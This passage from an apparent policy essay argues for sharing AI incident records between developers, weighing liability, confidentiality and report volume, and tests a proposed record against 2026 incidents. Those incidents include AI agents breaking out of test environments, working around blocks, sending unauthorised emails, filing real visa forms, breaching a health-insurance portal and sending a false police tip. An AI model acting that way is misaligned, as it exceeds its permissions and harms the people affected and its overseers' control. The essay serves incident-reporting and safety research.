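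To link incidents, developers need to share the underlying records as well as the lessons. A lesson contains only what someone has concluded from an incident, and Anthropic's first conclusion in July was mainly about a misconfigured connection. Another developer that received only this lesson would have checked its connections, but might not have looked for reckless behaviour. It would have needed the underlying record to find a cause that Anthropic had missed.

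### Objections to sharing records

Companies fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that a record of what failed and when engineers knew about it would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Matias and Zhang warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that the RAISE Act already gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

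The usual reply is a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they get back in instalments if they take part in good faith. Broad immunity could let a careless company avoid liability by filing a report. A narrower version, based on the aviation rules, would keep the report out of court and reduce penalties for unintended near misses, but would not protect anyone who concealed harm or kept repeating the same failure. Victims could still sue using other evidence.

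Trade secrets are a smaller problem, because the record doesn't have to include a model's design or training data. It must include the exact instructions, which may be confidential. A developer could keep the full text private and share a summary of the limits in the instructions, provided an investigator could later ask to see the original.

Records can also expose weaknesses that attackers might use. Security researchers therefore tell the affected company first and publish after a repair. They also mark documents to show how widely recipients may share them. The federal practices, for example, carry a mark that allows unrestricted sharing. An AI incident record could have a restricted version with the details and a public one with only the type of trigger, the response and the suspected cause. However, a developer may be unable to repair a model's disposition quickly, so the restricted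 period could last much longer than for a software flaw.

Another risk is a flood of minor reports. If a developer ran 100 million training episodes and reported each case of mild biased reasoning separately, Anthropic's rate of 2–4% would mean two to four million reports. The US car safety regulator struggled with about 330 complaints a day.

Developers could instead file one record for each recurring pattern, with a count, the dates and a few complete examples, like a parent incident with variants. More serious near misses would still get their own records. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. At CISA's estimate of 30 minutes per report, a thousand reports would take 500 hours, about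 a quarter of one person's working year. An AI incident record would take longer if someone had to investigate causes, but a first report could list the causes as unknown.

### Who could compare confidential records

A trusted body could receive the full records and keep them confidential. It would give each developer, model version and test supplier a permanent code and store the real names separately. Analysts could then see that the same model version appears in three incidents without knowing which developer made it. This would preserve the links that the ASRS loses when it removes identities. There are so few developers that analysts might still guess some names from the details, so the body would also have to restrict who can read the records.

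When a search found a possible link, a second analyst would check it, and the body would tell the developers involved which fields matched. For example, it might report that another company's agent had also gone outside its test after its target shut down. Each developer could then search its own logs, and they could agree to share more if the logs supported the match.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses whether a regulator or another agency should run one for AI. The FAA's experience in 1975 is an argument against choosing a regulator. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the part of NIST that helped write the federal practices, is an obvious candidate. But the White House recently asked the center's officials to report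 informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting concerns about the center's independence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies have already agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through a confidential channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found little information on how they use it. The agreement's category for threats covers unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, so an incident in which a model files a real visa form on its own would not fit it well.

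In another design, each company keeps its own records. A developer that finds an incident sends the others a search, such as "runs in which the model reached the internet although its instructions stated that it had no access". Each company runs the search on its own logs and returns the number of matches, with details of any serious ones. Something like this happened by accident in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search. This design protects secrets better than a central collection, but it depends on honest answers and comparable logs. It also can't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang note that developers can't observe incidents with those models, and argue that reporting should extend to the companies that deploy them.

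Either design might miss reports from ordinary users and victims. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Reports should go where someone will read them. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

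### Testing the record on the 2026 incidents

The proposed record could have connected some of the 2026 incidents before July, but only if people or software had created it soon enough.

| Event | Who could have created a record, and when | Most useful fields | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 break-in | Software at Anthropic, in January | Intended and actual permissions; test supplier | Close the connection before the other three break-ins |
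| Unauthorised emails and risky actions by Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, by February | Response to a block; model version | Search for similar behaviour in other models |
| Gemini break-ins | Google or the test supplier, Irregular, once either noticed | Actual permissions; test supplier | Warn Irregular's other clients |
| First visa applications (D) | Software at Anthropic, in May | Actual permissions; response to a block | Prevent the August applications |

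The January case offered the best chance to act in time. Software could have compared the two permissions entries after every test and flagged the mismatch, and anyone who checked the mismatch before April would have had time to close the connection. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have helped, because nobody noticed the break-in.

The supplier field could have spread the warning further. If Irregular had received the January record and checked its exercises for other clients, it might have found the opening that Gemini used in May. A record of the Gemini case could also have warned Anthropic. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. It is unclear when Google or Irregular first knew, so a prompt report might have come too late to prevent some of Anthropic's incidents. The report could still have exposed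 those incidents sooner, since Anthropic's search was quick once it started.

Finding the behavioural link before July would have been harder. Anthropic had already published its notes on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but they were hard to find in long risk reports. If the notes had been filed as records with a field for how the model responded to a block, a search in April could have returned both models. If OpenAI had also filed similar records from its own training and testing by then, the search might have shown the same behaviour in models from two developers. That result would have been a good reason to test models on tasks with no permitted solution. It would not have shown that the behaviour had one cause, or how dangerous it was about to become.

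For other incidents, faster reporting would have achieved little without faster detection. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. A complete record filed on the day of detection would still have come too late for anyone to use in July.
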